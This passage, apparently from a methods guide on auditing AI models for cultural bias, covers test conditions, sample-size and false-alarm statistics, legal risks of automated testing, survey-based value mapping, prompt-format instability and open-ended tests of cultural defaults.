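| Date, time and time zone | The provider may update the system during the audit |
| Route (app, website, API or reseller) and the full model name | The same model can answer differently by different routes |
| Account type and subscription | Providers may send free and paying users to different models |
| Country, network and browser language | The product may use them to choose a country's norms |
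| Memory, chat history and personal settings | Earlier conversations can change an answer |
| Tools available and tools used, especially web search | A search replaces some of the model's own knowledge with current web pages |
| System prompt, randomness and reasoning settings | The auditor controls these through the API and can report them exactly |
| The exact prompt and its place in the conversation | Small changes of wording can alter the answer |
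| The whole answer as displayed, with links, warnings and errors | A copied or shortened answer may lack the part that matters |

Pu and colleagues ran into several problems of this kind. ChatGPT's copy button left out a short introduction that users saw above GPT-5.4's answers, so the team had to select the text by hand. They also chose ChatGPT Health, a mode for medical questions, for all 50 questions, but it switched on for only 42. The other eight were about someone else's health. If the team had not recorded which mode answered each question, they would have mixed answers from two systems.

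A model name ending in "latest" can point to a new model at any time, while a dated name is meant to keep pointing to the same one. The dated version is better for an audit that others should be able to repeat. The "latest" version may be closer to what users are getting now, though Kirgis and colleagues found that even the versions OpenAI provided for studying ChatGPT's behaviour didn't match ChatGPT.

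Both Wang's and Pu's teams used fresh conversations without memory. This makes results easier to compare, but real users have histories, and Pu and colleagues expect those to widen the gap between product and API. An auditor can run the main test in fresh conversations and repeat part of it from accounts with a history. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (August 2026) tested Google's AI under both conditions. For the Kenyan audit, the repeat should use accounts in Kenya, because the answers a university network in the United States receives may differ from those a teacher in Nairobi sees.

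### How many prompts to send

Suppose that the assistant leaves out the colonial power's use of torture in 10% of its answers about Algeria and 20% of its answers about Kenya. The auditor doesn't know this and wants enough prompts to detect it. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and ask for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of finding one that does. For two groups of independent prompts, the number needed in each group is

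n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. The divisor is the square of the difference to be detected, so small differences require many prompts. To tell 10% from 15%, the auditor would need about 680 prompts in each group.

Independence is hard to achieve because auditors often write several variants of each question so that the result doesn't depend on one wording (the next section deals with that source of noise). If the assistant mentions torture in its answer to one of ten variants of a question about detention camps, it will probably do so in the others, so the ten answers are not ten separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of variants per topic and ρ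 is the correlation between answers on the same topic. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the auditor needs 5.5 times as many prompts, or about 1,080 in each group.

| Variants per topic | Topics needed per group | Prompts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 2 | 147 | 294 |
| 5 | 118 | 590 |
| 10 | 108 | 1,080 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the auditor would need at least 98 topics, however many variants they used. If the auditor can think of enough topics, adding topics is more efficient than adding variants. Repeating an identical prompt usually adds even less than a new variant. In tests by Wang and colleagues, two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong about 97% of the time through the API and 95% in the products.

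An auditor who treated the 1,080 prompts as independent would report a margin of error less than half its true size. The correlation is unknown beforehand, so it's worth running a pilot to estimate it, with a few variants on each of 20 or 30 topics. Matching prompts can reduce the required sample size. If every question about Kenya has an equivalent about Algeria, the auditor can analyse the difference within each pair, which removes some of the variation between topics.

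These numbers also determine how long the audit takes. To avoid overloading the chat products, Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours. At that pace, two groups of 1,080 prompts would take about 43 hours.

### Testing many claims at once

Most audits make more than one comparison. If an audit compares English with 20 other languages at the 5% significance level, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm even when the assistant treats all the languages equally. The chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent comparisons is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

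The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, a result counts only if its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance) is below 0.25%. Gao and colleagues used this correction when they combined three sets of prompts. The correction keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to find, so the example would need about 373 prompts instead of 196, before any allowance for variants.

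The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5% × 1/20, the second with 5% × 2/20, and so on. The largest p-value below its limit counts as a finding, and so do all smaller ones. Wang and colleagues used this procedure for their 63 comparisons of seven systems on nine tests.

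Bonferroni suits a few serious accusations, such as the four claims about Kenyan history, where one false alarm could discredit the audit. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for a broad search across languages or topics that the auditor intends to follow up. Both work only if the auditor counts every comparison, including those without a significant result. Listing the comparisons before the first query makes that easy to check.

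### Choosing queries as the audit goes on

The calculations so far assume that the auditor fixes all the prompts in advance. An auditor can also choose each batch of prompts based on earlier answers, a method called active auditing. In *Audit Me If You Can* (January 2026), Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues applied it to systems that give each text a score, such as a rating of how toxic a comment is. They measured bias as the difference between how well a system ranks texts for one group of people and how well it does so for another.

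The BAFA method starts with a small, varied sample of texts. It then trains two small language models to reproduce the scores received so far. One is trained to make the difference between the groups as large as is consistent with those scores, and the other to make it as small. The true difference probably lies between the two. BAFA next queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, since those answers will narrow the range fastest, and it stops when the range is narrow enough.

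BAFA needed far fewer queries than ordinary sampling when the auditor wanted a precise estimate. It took 144 queries on average to get within 0.02 of the true difference on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups took 5,956. The researchers had deliberately made the system in that test very biased. In a second, more realistic test, GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies, and BAFA needed 340 queries while ordinary sampling needed 1,748. With a looser target of 0.05, the gap in the second test narrowed to 148 queries against 212. BAFA was also less accurate than ordinary sampling for roughly the first hundred queries of that test.

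Auditors can't yet use BAFA for much of a cultural bias audit, because it needs texts with known correct labels and a numerical score for each answer. It could check whether a moderation system misjudges comments in Kenyan English, but not whether an essay on Mau Mau takes a British view. It also needs a lot of computing power, which Hartmann and colleagues admit conflicts with their aim of helping auditors who have little money. And because BAFA selects unusual texts, auditors can't treat its queries as a random sample to estimate anything else.

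### Terms of service and legal protection

Automated testing of a consumer product may break its terms of service. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study and warn that others who repeat it could face legal or practical obstacles. Testing through the API carries the least legal risk because providers sell API access for automated use, but the results may misrepresent the consumer product.

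The most likely penalty is a closed account, which can end an audit halfway through. A provider could also sue for breach of contract. In the United States, researchers have worried about prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. A federal district court eased that worry in 2020 in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a case brought by academics who wanted to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination. The court held that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't stop companies from closing accounts.

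Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test systems in good faith and in the public interest, and not to suspend their accounts. If a company decides for itself who is acting in good faith, it can withhold protection from its critics. Policies of this kind also grew out of computer security, and one written for people who report security flaws may not cover a bias auditor who asks a thousand questions about Kenyan history.

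Developers have mostly offered researchers help with using the API. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give approved researchers free API credits, which make an audit cheaper but don't permit automated testing of the chat product. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require a research interface that reproduces what consumers get, at least for health. Such an interface would solve most of the problems in this section if auditors could check it against the real product. A provider could also recognise an auditor's traffic and treat it differently, a risk that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* raises for API sellers. A sample of answers from ordinary users' accounts, given with their consent, is therefore a valuable check on any official route.

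## Comparing a model's answers with human surveys

An auditor can find out whose values a model's answers resemble by asking it survey questions that people around the world have already answered. Most such studies draw on the World Values Survey, which has polled people in waves since 1981 and now covers 120 countries and territories. Many summarise the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the survey.

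### From ten questions to a point on a map

The map's horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, trust and taking part in public life. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion, national pride and obedience, to secular-rational ones. Answers to ten survey questions determine a country's position on the map. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describe the subjects that belong mainly to each axis.

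| Question | Possible answers | Main axis |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you? | Four levels | Survival to self-expression |
| Can you trust most people? | Yes, or you must be careful | Survival to self-expression |
| Have you signed a petition? | Have, might, never would | Survival to self-expression |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 to 10 | Survival to self-expression |
| Which two national goals matter most? | Order, more say for people, lower inflation, free speech | Survival to self-expression |
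| How important is God in your life? | 1 to 10 | Traditional to secular |
| Is abortion justifiable? | 1 to 10 | Traditional to secular |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | Four levels | Traditional to secular |
| Would more respect for authority be good? | Good, bad, don't mind | Traditional to secular |
| Which qualities should children learn at home? | Up to five from a list of eleven | Traditional to secular |

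The best-known attempt to put language models on this map is by Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They first rebuilt the map from 393,536 people's answers, collected between 2005 and 2022, and then added the models. The procedure has five steps:

1. Standardise each answer by subtracting the average of all respondents' answers to that question and dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers vary. If the average were 4 and the standard deviation 3, an answer of 10 would become (10 − 4) / 3 = 2.
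2. Find the axes with principal component analysis. This technique looks for the weighted sum of the ten standardised answers that varies most from person to person, and then for another weighted sum, uncorrelated with it, that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. A rotation then turns the axes so that each question counts mainly towards one of them.
3. Convert the two sums, PC1 and PC2, to the map's usual scale: x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 and y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01.
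4. Average the positions of the people in each country.
5. Put the same ten questions to the model, and treat its answers as if they came from one more respondent, with the averages, weights and scale from the human data.

The distance between a model and a country is then the length of a straight line between their points. Tao and colleagues could place 107 countries and territories on these axes. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in people's answers, so two models at the same point can still answer several of the ten questions differently.

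The map has a good record with people. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) notes that independent studies have recovered similar axes from different periods. A model's answers are harder to interpret. *Measuring the Machine* points out that some of the survey's questions are more about people's experience than their values, and it is hard to say what being happy or signing a petition would mean for a model. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested ten models and found that they switched between answering as a person and answering as a machine. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time very important and sometimes not at all important, adding in the latter case that an AI doesn't need any.

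A country's point is an average over thousands of people who disagree, while a model's point usually reflects one answer per question. If half a country answered 1 on abortion and half answered 10, the average would be 5.5, and a model that gave the same answer as either half would look far from the country. A model that always picks the extreme option can even fall outside the range of all countries.

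### The tilt in five GPT models

Tao and colleagues tested five successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. They told each model, in English, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question". To reduce the influence of any one wording, they also tried variants such as "typical person" and "world citizen", ten in all, and averaged the results. (GPT-3 answered only one variant, because OpenAI withdrew it too soon.)

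All five models leaned towards self-expression values. They were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African and Islamic ones. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The distance from Jordan doesn't prove bias, because no single point can be close to all 107 countries. But the prompt asked the models to answer as an average human being, and Finns' answers don't match the global average.

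The models differed on the vertical axis. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o gave more secular answers, GPT-4 Turbo gave more traditional ones, and the other two were near the global average. Tao and colleagues suggested that changes in training might explain the differences, but they could only speculate because OpenAI had disclosed so little about the models after GPT-3.

In 2023 Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. They found that a model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

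### Changing the format of the questions

These comparisons assume that a model's cultural position is fairly constant. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They checked whether answers stay the same when only the format changes (stability), whether agreement with a country on a few subjects predicts agreement on others (extrapolability), and whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a particular country (steerability).

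One test of stability used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with answers from 15 countries, converting every four-point answer to a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114, about a third of the distance between two neighbouring answers. Reversing the order of the options, or having the model reply with the text of an option instead of its number, often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114. An auditor who finds a gap of that size between a model and a country might therefore only be seeing an effect of the order of the options.

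Khan and colleagues have shown that the effect of survey format on a model's answers can be as large as the differences an auditor hopes to measure. They did not try the same changes on people, whose answers also depend on how a survey presents its options, so they have not shown that models are more easily swayed than human respondents.

A model's stated values might differ from those it acts on, so the team also ran an indirect test with job applications. They took letters from a collection of 813 cover letters for technology jobs and used GPT-4o to rewrite each as a pair with the same content but opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The tones came from the six dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, which also include "power distance" (the acceptance of unequal power) and long-term versus short-term orientation.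 They used 100 letters for each dimension, which produced 600 pairs. The team then asked the five models which letter they preferred, or how likely they were to select each candidate.

The researchers varied four things about this task:

- whether the model compared the two letters directly or rated each one separately
- whether it had to explain its reasoning before giving a rating
- whether the rating scale had four, five or six points
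- whether the prompt cast the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

Each change significantly altered the models' preferences on at least three of the six dimensions. Asking for reasons had the largest effect, on the ratings of letters with a long-term or short-term orientation, but it hardly changed the ratings for power distance. Some of these changes are less trivial than others. Khan and colleagues assume that a hiring manager and a career coach should like the same letters, but one could reasonably disagree. The number of points on the scale should be irrelevant, and its effects, though often statistically significant, were small.

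The choice of options can also create an apparent bias or hide a real one. In an earlier study, Mazeika and colleagues made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued those lives unequally. Khan and colleagues also found unequal preferences when they gave GPT-4o a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison between 11 countries. They therefore warn against treating forced choices as evidence of deep-seated bias. However, a model may have learned in training that neutrality is the acceptable answer, and still favour some countries when a task has no neutral option. An auditor should try both formats and report both results.

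Agreement on a few subjects was a poor guide to agreement on others. The models completed Hofstede's 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by the similarity of their scores. Groups based on a few of the survey's six dimensions matched those based on all six little better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so the problem is generalising from a few dimensions, whether people or models answer. If a model agrees with Japanese respondents about work, an auditor can't assume that it agrees with them about religion.

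The results of a comparison also depend on how the auditor collects and scores the answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models with people in five countries, using the World Values Survey in three languages. The results changed with whether the model answered directly or reasoned step by step, and whether the researcher took its most probable answer or sampled answers according to their probability. These choices could make a model look more or less similar to the human respondents than it was. Two common measures of similarity also agreed only weakly. Libovický recommends step-by-step reasoning, dozens of samples per question and more than one measure.

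### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, turned the problem of unstable answers into a number that an auditor can calculate for each question. They tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers on the ten questions, and compared them with 88 countries. For a given model and question, the ratio is

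noise-to-signal ratio = (variation by chance + variation by wording) / spread between models.

All three quantities are standard deviations. To measure chance variation, the researchers asked a question ten times in the same words. To measure variation by wording, they wrote each of the ten respondent descriptions from Tao and colleagues in a neutral, a friendly and a "combative" tone, which gave 30 versions of the instructions. The combative versions were mild and mostly told the model to be direct. The spread is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers to the question.

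Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.3 by chance and by 0.9 with the wording of the question, and the spread between models is 1.0. The ratio of noise to spread is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the typical difference between models, so one answer from this model is weak evidence of how it differs from the others.

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that the researchers could score, or 42%. The answers on abortion and national goals were the least reliable, and those on children's qualities and respect for authority the most. These are some of the models' results, with their map positions under the neutral tone:

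| Model | Survival (−) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (−) to secular (+) | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

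The tilt that Tao and colleagues reported appeared again. All ten models with a position on the map, including the Chinese ones, were in the self-expression half. The other two had no position because they refused to answer some questions. On the vertical axis, the ten ranged from clearly traditional to very secular, with two Qwen models above the top of the researchers' chart.

The positions of individual models were much less stable. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 map units, a distance comparable to that between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models towards self-expression and secular values, so an auditor can't count on the effects of different tones to cancel out. Distances on the two studies' maps also may not be comparable, because Nguyen and Ahmad averaged each country's answers before finding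 the axes, whereas Tao and colleagues did so afterwards.

Nine of the 12 models were small enough to run on a personal computer, and GPT-4o was already two years old. Larger, newer models may be steadier. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent in the group, had a ratio above 1 on only one question. But its true ratios are probably higher, because the researchers could not vary its random seed, the number that determines a model's chance choices, and recorded its chance variation as zero.

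#### What the ratio depends on

The denominator measures the spread among the models in the panel, so the same answers can pass in one study and fail in another. If the auditor in the example added some very different models and the spread rose to 2.0, the ratio would fall from 1.2 to 0.6. With a panel of similar models and a spread of 0.5, the ratio would rise to 2.4.

The ratio is therefore suitable for testing whether two models differ, but much less suitable for testing whether models differ from people. If all the models in a panel rated homosexuality between 9 and 10, the spread would be tiny and the ratio could be high, even though every model was far from the average Chinese or Nigerian respondent. To compare models with people, the auditor could instead divide by the standard deviation between countries, much as Khan and colleagues did when they compared format effects with 0.114.

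A model can also be unstable despite a low ratio. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57 on the justifiability of homosexuality, but 25 of 29 rewordings of the question changed its answer. The ratio was low because the 12 models differed so much on this question.

Adding the two kinds of noise is a choice too. If they are independent, the usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, this lowers the ratio from 1.2 to √(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.95, so the question passes. Some of the real results also change from fail to pass. The ratio for Phi3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, drops from 1.35 to 0.95 on homosexuality. Nguyen and Ahmad call their sum a conservative upper limit on the noise, so 49 is also a high estimate of the number of failures.

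The ratio describes the reliability of a single answer. Averaging over many wordings gives a steadier result, though 30 wordings of one question are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. The wording should also stay close to the survey's. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" to get around one model's refusals, that question had the highest median ratio of the ten, 1.45. Returning to the survey's wording, "How important is God in your life?", lowered it to 0.95.

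Nguyen and Ahmad stress that a reliable answer may still fail to measure culture. Qwen2.5-3B gave almost the same answers however the questions were worded, but those answers placed it outside the range of the chart.

### Naming a country or changing the language

Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as a person born and living in a particular country. Compared with prompts that named no country, this reduced the average distance between GPT-4o's answers and that country's from 2.42 to 1.57, and improved the match for 71% of countries. The distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but the distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

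Khan and colleagues got worse results when they compared answers question by question. With a prompt that told the model which country's people to represent, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between people of different countries. After they optimised the prompt with examples of human answers, the ratio was still 1.94. On average, people from another country were therefore a better guide to a country's views than a model was. Some of this gap probably comes from comparing a model's whole-number answers with national averages.

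*LLMs and Cultural Values* separated the effect of naming a country from the effect of using its language. It collected 332,640 answers from ten models, covering 11 countries and 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's survey. It paired each country with one language, such as India with Hindi. The table shows average correlations with human answers on 23 World Values Survey questions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

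| Prompt | Do countries differ in the right way on a question? | Do the answers fit the target country's overall pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, no country named | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Local language, country named | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| English, country named | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Naming a country in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to those of its people than using its language did, and doing both was no better overall than naming the country in English. With either method, the models' answers still leaned towards those of people in Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. When the prompt asked in English for an Indian person's view, the answers had a correlation of 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.72 with those of Americans. Japanese respondents' answers to these questions are close to those of respondents in the other three countries.

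The models' answers were most skewed on a few subjects. On most questions they gave fairly neutral answers, and on four of ten ethical questions their average was within a point of the human average. But they rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 8.7 out of 10, compared with a human average of 4.6. Even with prompts aimed at China, their answers averaged 8.4, compared with 2.3 among Chinese respondents. A single score for cultural similarity would hide these differences between subjects.

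When a model is tested in several languages, translation can change the meaning of a question. The survey's English question is about "having casual sex", but the official German version is about sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic version is about sex outside marriage. If a model answers more strictly in Arabic, the different wording may be the reason. Human respondents also answered these different versions, so the survey's national averages are not perfectly comparable either.

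Language effects also vary by topic. *Clash of Languages* (November 2026) found that the language of a prompt shifts the position that models treat as politically neutral, but no language leaned consistently across the 14 topics. The two languages that differed most on one topic differed less, or in the opposite direction, on others. An auditor who compares English with Chinese on one topic therefore can't generalise the result to politics as a whole.

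Recent models are much better at representing a named country. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared survey results from 40 countries with the answers of four models: GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked each model what share of the population would choose each option, to avoid comparing one answer with an average. Their map uses a smaller scale than that of Tao and colleagues, and the average country on it was 0.40 units from the centre. The models' answers were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the latest survey results when the prompt named no country, and 0.15 to 0.24 units when it did.

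This result is more encouraging than that of Khan and colleagues, partly because the models are newer. The method can also hide errors, since mistakes on separate questions can cancel out when ten answers are reduced to two coordinates. Some of the tilt remained even with the country named. Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries too far towards self-expression, though Gemini did not. On the vertical axis, Qwen erred towards secular values and the other three towards traditional ones. Four of the five least accurate placements were in East and Southeast Asia, and Thailand's was the least accurate of all.

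The models' answers were often out of date as well. Daryani and colleagues found that the survey that best matched a model's answers for a country was, on average, between 4.5 years (Gemini) and 7.0 years (Claude) older than that country's most recent one. Adding the year to the prompt made almost no difference. An auditor should therefore state which survey year they used for comparison, because a model that looks biased when compared with the latest data may match an older survey quite well.

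A prompt that names a country mainly tests the model's knowledge of that country. To find the model's default assumptions, as in the test with emergency numbers, the auditor has to leave the country out of the prompt.

### Which claims the results can support

An auditor can be fairly confident that many language models lean towards self-expression values. Tao and colleagues found this in all five of their models, Nguyen and Ahmad in all ten that they could place, and Daryani and colleagues in three of four. These studies used the same ten questions, so they could share a flaw. *LLMs and Cultural Values* provides more independent evidence because it used a wider set of questions in 11 languages and still found that models were closest to countries with strong self-expression values.

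"Western" describes the same tilt less precisely, because models' answers are also close to Japan's and don't all lean the same way on the axis from traditional to secular values. Naming the axis where the tilt appears is more accurate, and naming the questions on which the models and the people differ is better still.

An auditor testing a single product can say which way its answers lean if the lean persists when the wording, tone and format change. A fair finding might be that an assistant, asked in English with no country specified, gave more self-expressive answers than the average of the surveyed countries under all 30 wordings. The auditor could not conclude that the assistant has Finnish values, because another tone might put it nearest to a different country. To rank two assistants by their distance from Jordan, or to claim that an update had made one of them more secular, the auditor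 would need a difference clearly larger than the noise in both measurements.

It also helps to settle on the prompts before seeing any answers. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance, as many social scientists do, since someone who tries enough formats can find one that produces almost any result. Nguyen and Ahmad want researchers to report at least one alternative system prompt, give the ratio for each question, and show a model's position as a region instead of a dot.

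None of these precautions can show how a model behaves outside a survey. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with how they act, but that we can't assume the same of a language model. For example, an assistant that rates respect for authority as bad may still write very deferential letters to a user's boss.

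## Testing for cultural defaults in open-ended tasks

People ask an assistant for a dinner menu or help with a form, often without saying where they live. The model then has to make assumptions, which are its cultural defaults. Survey answers may be a poor guide to these defaults, since people rarely ask an assistant survey questions such as how important God is. Khan and colleagues used cover letters, which are closer to real tasks, but their models still only had to rate or choose.

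Even a model's description of a user may not match how it responds to that user. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, showed models pictures and asked questions such as what the temperature was. Without any clue to the user's country, the models usually declined to guess it. When they did guess, the most common answer was the United States, which one version of Qwen gave 94% of the time. Yet the models mostly answered in metric units, where an auditor who had only asked them for the user's country would have predicted Fahrenheit.

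A more direct test leaves the culture out of a task and checks which one the answer fits.

### Choosing between equally valid options

*DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 304 everyday questions about food, family and leisure. Each question had four acceptable answers, each from a different culture, and the study covered 12 cultures in all. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options were eggs (which the researchers labelled American), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (UK). The models did not see these labels. The researchers also rotated the order of the options, because models tend to favour particular answer letters.

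A model's score for each culture is the number of times it picked that culture's option divided by the number of times that option appeared. The 12 scores are then scaled to add up to 100%, so a model with no preference would give each culture 8.3%. On average, the UK got 18.2% and the US 17.0%, while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria got 3.0% each. This means the models picked the British option roughly 55% of the time when it was available and the Ethiopian option roughly 9%, compared with 25% for random choice.

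When the researchers added the user's location to the prompt, models picked the matching option 43% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. When the prompt also said that the user wanted something "locally appropriate", the range rose to between 50% and 66%, but models still missed the Northern Nigerian option in 59% of cases.

Arora and colleagues' figures seem to show that context narrows the gap between four well-represented cultures (the UK, the US, South Korea and China) and three poorly represented ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam), although they conclude that it widens the gap. For prompts without context, they report a gap between shares that add up to 100%. For prompts with context, the gap they report averages about 17 percentage points, which is too large for such shares but fits the difference in how often models picked the matching option. By that second measure,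 context narrowed the gap from about 30 points (41% against 11%) to 17 (65% against 48%).

In another condition, the prompt included a fact about each option, such as that porridge is a common breakfast in West Java. The combined share of the UK and US stayed at about 35%. One similar fact about every option gives a model no reason to change its answer, though Arora and colleagues take the result as evidence of a deeply entrenched preference. The order of the facts did affect the answers. Models picked the option whose fact came first 28% to 42% of the time, so an auditor who adds facts should rotate their order too.

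The main threat to validity is the labelling of options by culture. Porridge is also a traditional British breakfast, and people eat eggs in most of the world. A model that picks eggs because they are widely eaten counts as favouring the US, and one that offers porridge to a British user counts as ignoring the user's location. An auditor can reduce this problem by asking people from each culture which options are normal there and dropping those that fit several cultures.

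### Writing interviews

Multiple-choice questions can't show what a model would write without the options. *InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) had five models write interviews in which a reporter asks a local person about their culture. (An earlier version, *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?*, called the test CultureLens.) The 4,000 prompts combined ten countries, four wordings and 100 descriptions of the interviewee. None of them specified where the reporter came from.

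The score for each country is the percentage of interviews in which the reporter sounds like an outsider. The United States averaged 11%. GPT-4o's reporters sounded like outsiders in 6.5% of interviews set in the United States, 42% of those set in China and 73% of those set in Papua New Guinea. In one pair of examples, the reporter asked an American entrepreneur about the challenges facing small businesses, and a Chinese entrepreneur about the role of traditional culture in the technology industry.

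The main threat to validity is that the researchers relied on another language model to judge whether a reporter sounds like an outsider, which is subjective. The English prompts may also have made the reporters sound more like outsiders, because a reporter who writes about Cuba in English is probably writing for foreigners. Repeating the Cuban interviews in Spanish would test this.

An auditor should also report the score for each country, not only the gap between them. When Wan, Chen and Chang added fairness instructions to the prompt, the gap for Qwen shrank from 55 points to about 10, but this was because Qwen's reporters now sounded like outsiders almost everywhere. They did so in 89% of American interviews, up from 4%.

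### Swapping names, foods and places

A third design uses matched prompts that differ only in their cultural details. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) replaced the names, foods, places and similar details in 1,198 school maths problems with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia or Suriname, but kept the numbers the same. They tested 14 models of the GPT-4o generation and counted a problem as solved only if the model got it right on all three attempts.

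Because every problem has an original and an adapted version, the researchers could use McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs in which the model solved one version but not the other. Suppose a model solves 60 problems only in the original version and 30 only in the Pakistani version. If the setting made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time. The actual drops in accuracy ranged from 0.3 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B.

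However, the swaps may have changed more than the culture. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that models had probably seen the original problems in training, so any rewording might lower the score. Some new versions were also odd. In one, two people go door to door selling boxes of sai bhaji, a spinach and lentil dish, instead of chocolate bars. To control for this, an auditor can also swap American details for other, equally unusual American ones and check whether accuracy falls just as much, in which case culture is not the cause.

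The auditor can also let the model make the substitutions. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) examines 1,260 maths problems that models translated, and pairs each name, food or place in the original with the model's replacement. Such pairs can show whether a model uses the same few names and dishes in every problem it adapts.

An auditor can test what a model assumes about a user by changing only the user's name. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora et al., 2025) used 900 popular first names from 30 countries in requests for suggestions about food, clothing and traditions. Its score is the share of answers that lean towards the culture of the name, minus the share that lean that way when the prompt gives no name. Without the subtraction, a model that suggests Italian food to everyone would seem to be reacting to Italian names. Adding a name raised the average share from 0.1% to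 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. Korean and Japanese names had some of the strongest effects.

The main weakness of this test is that a name is an unreliable sign of culture. Models gave users called Maria Mexican, American or Italian suggestions about ten times as often as Portuguese ones. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six ways of indicating a user's background and found that the choice could change a study's conclusions about bias. An auditor should therefore try at least one cue besides the name, such as a direct statement of where the user comes from.

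### Metaphors in creative writing

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, tested cultural defaults in creative writing. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor. Each prompt either specified the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil, or named no country. They ran each version 20 times for each of five subjects (time, death, success, family and freedom), collecting 600 metaphors, all in English.

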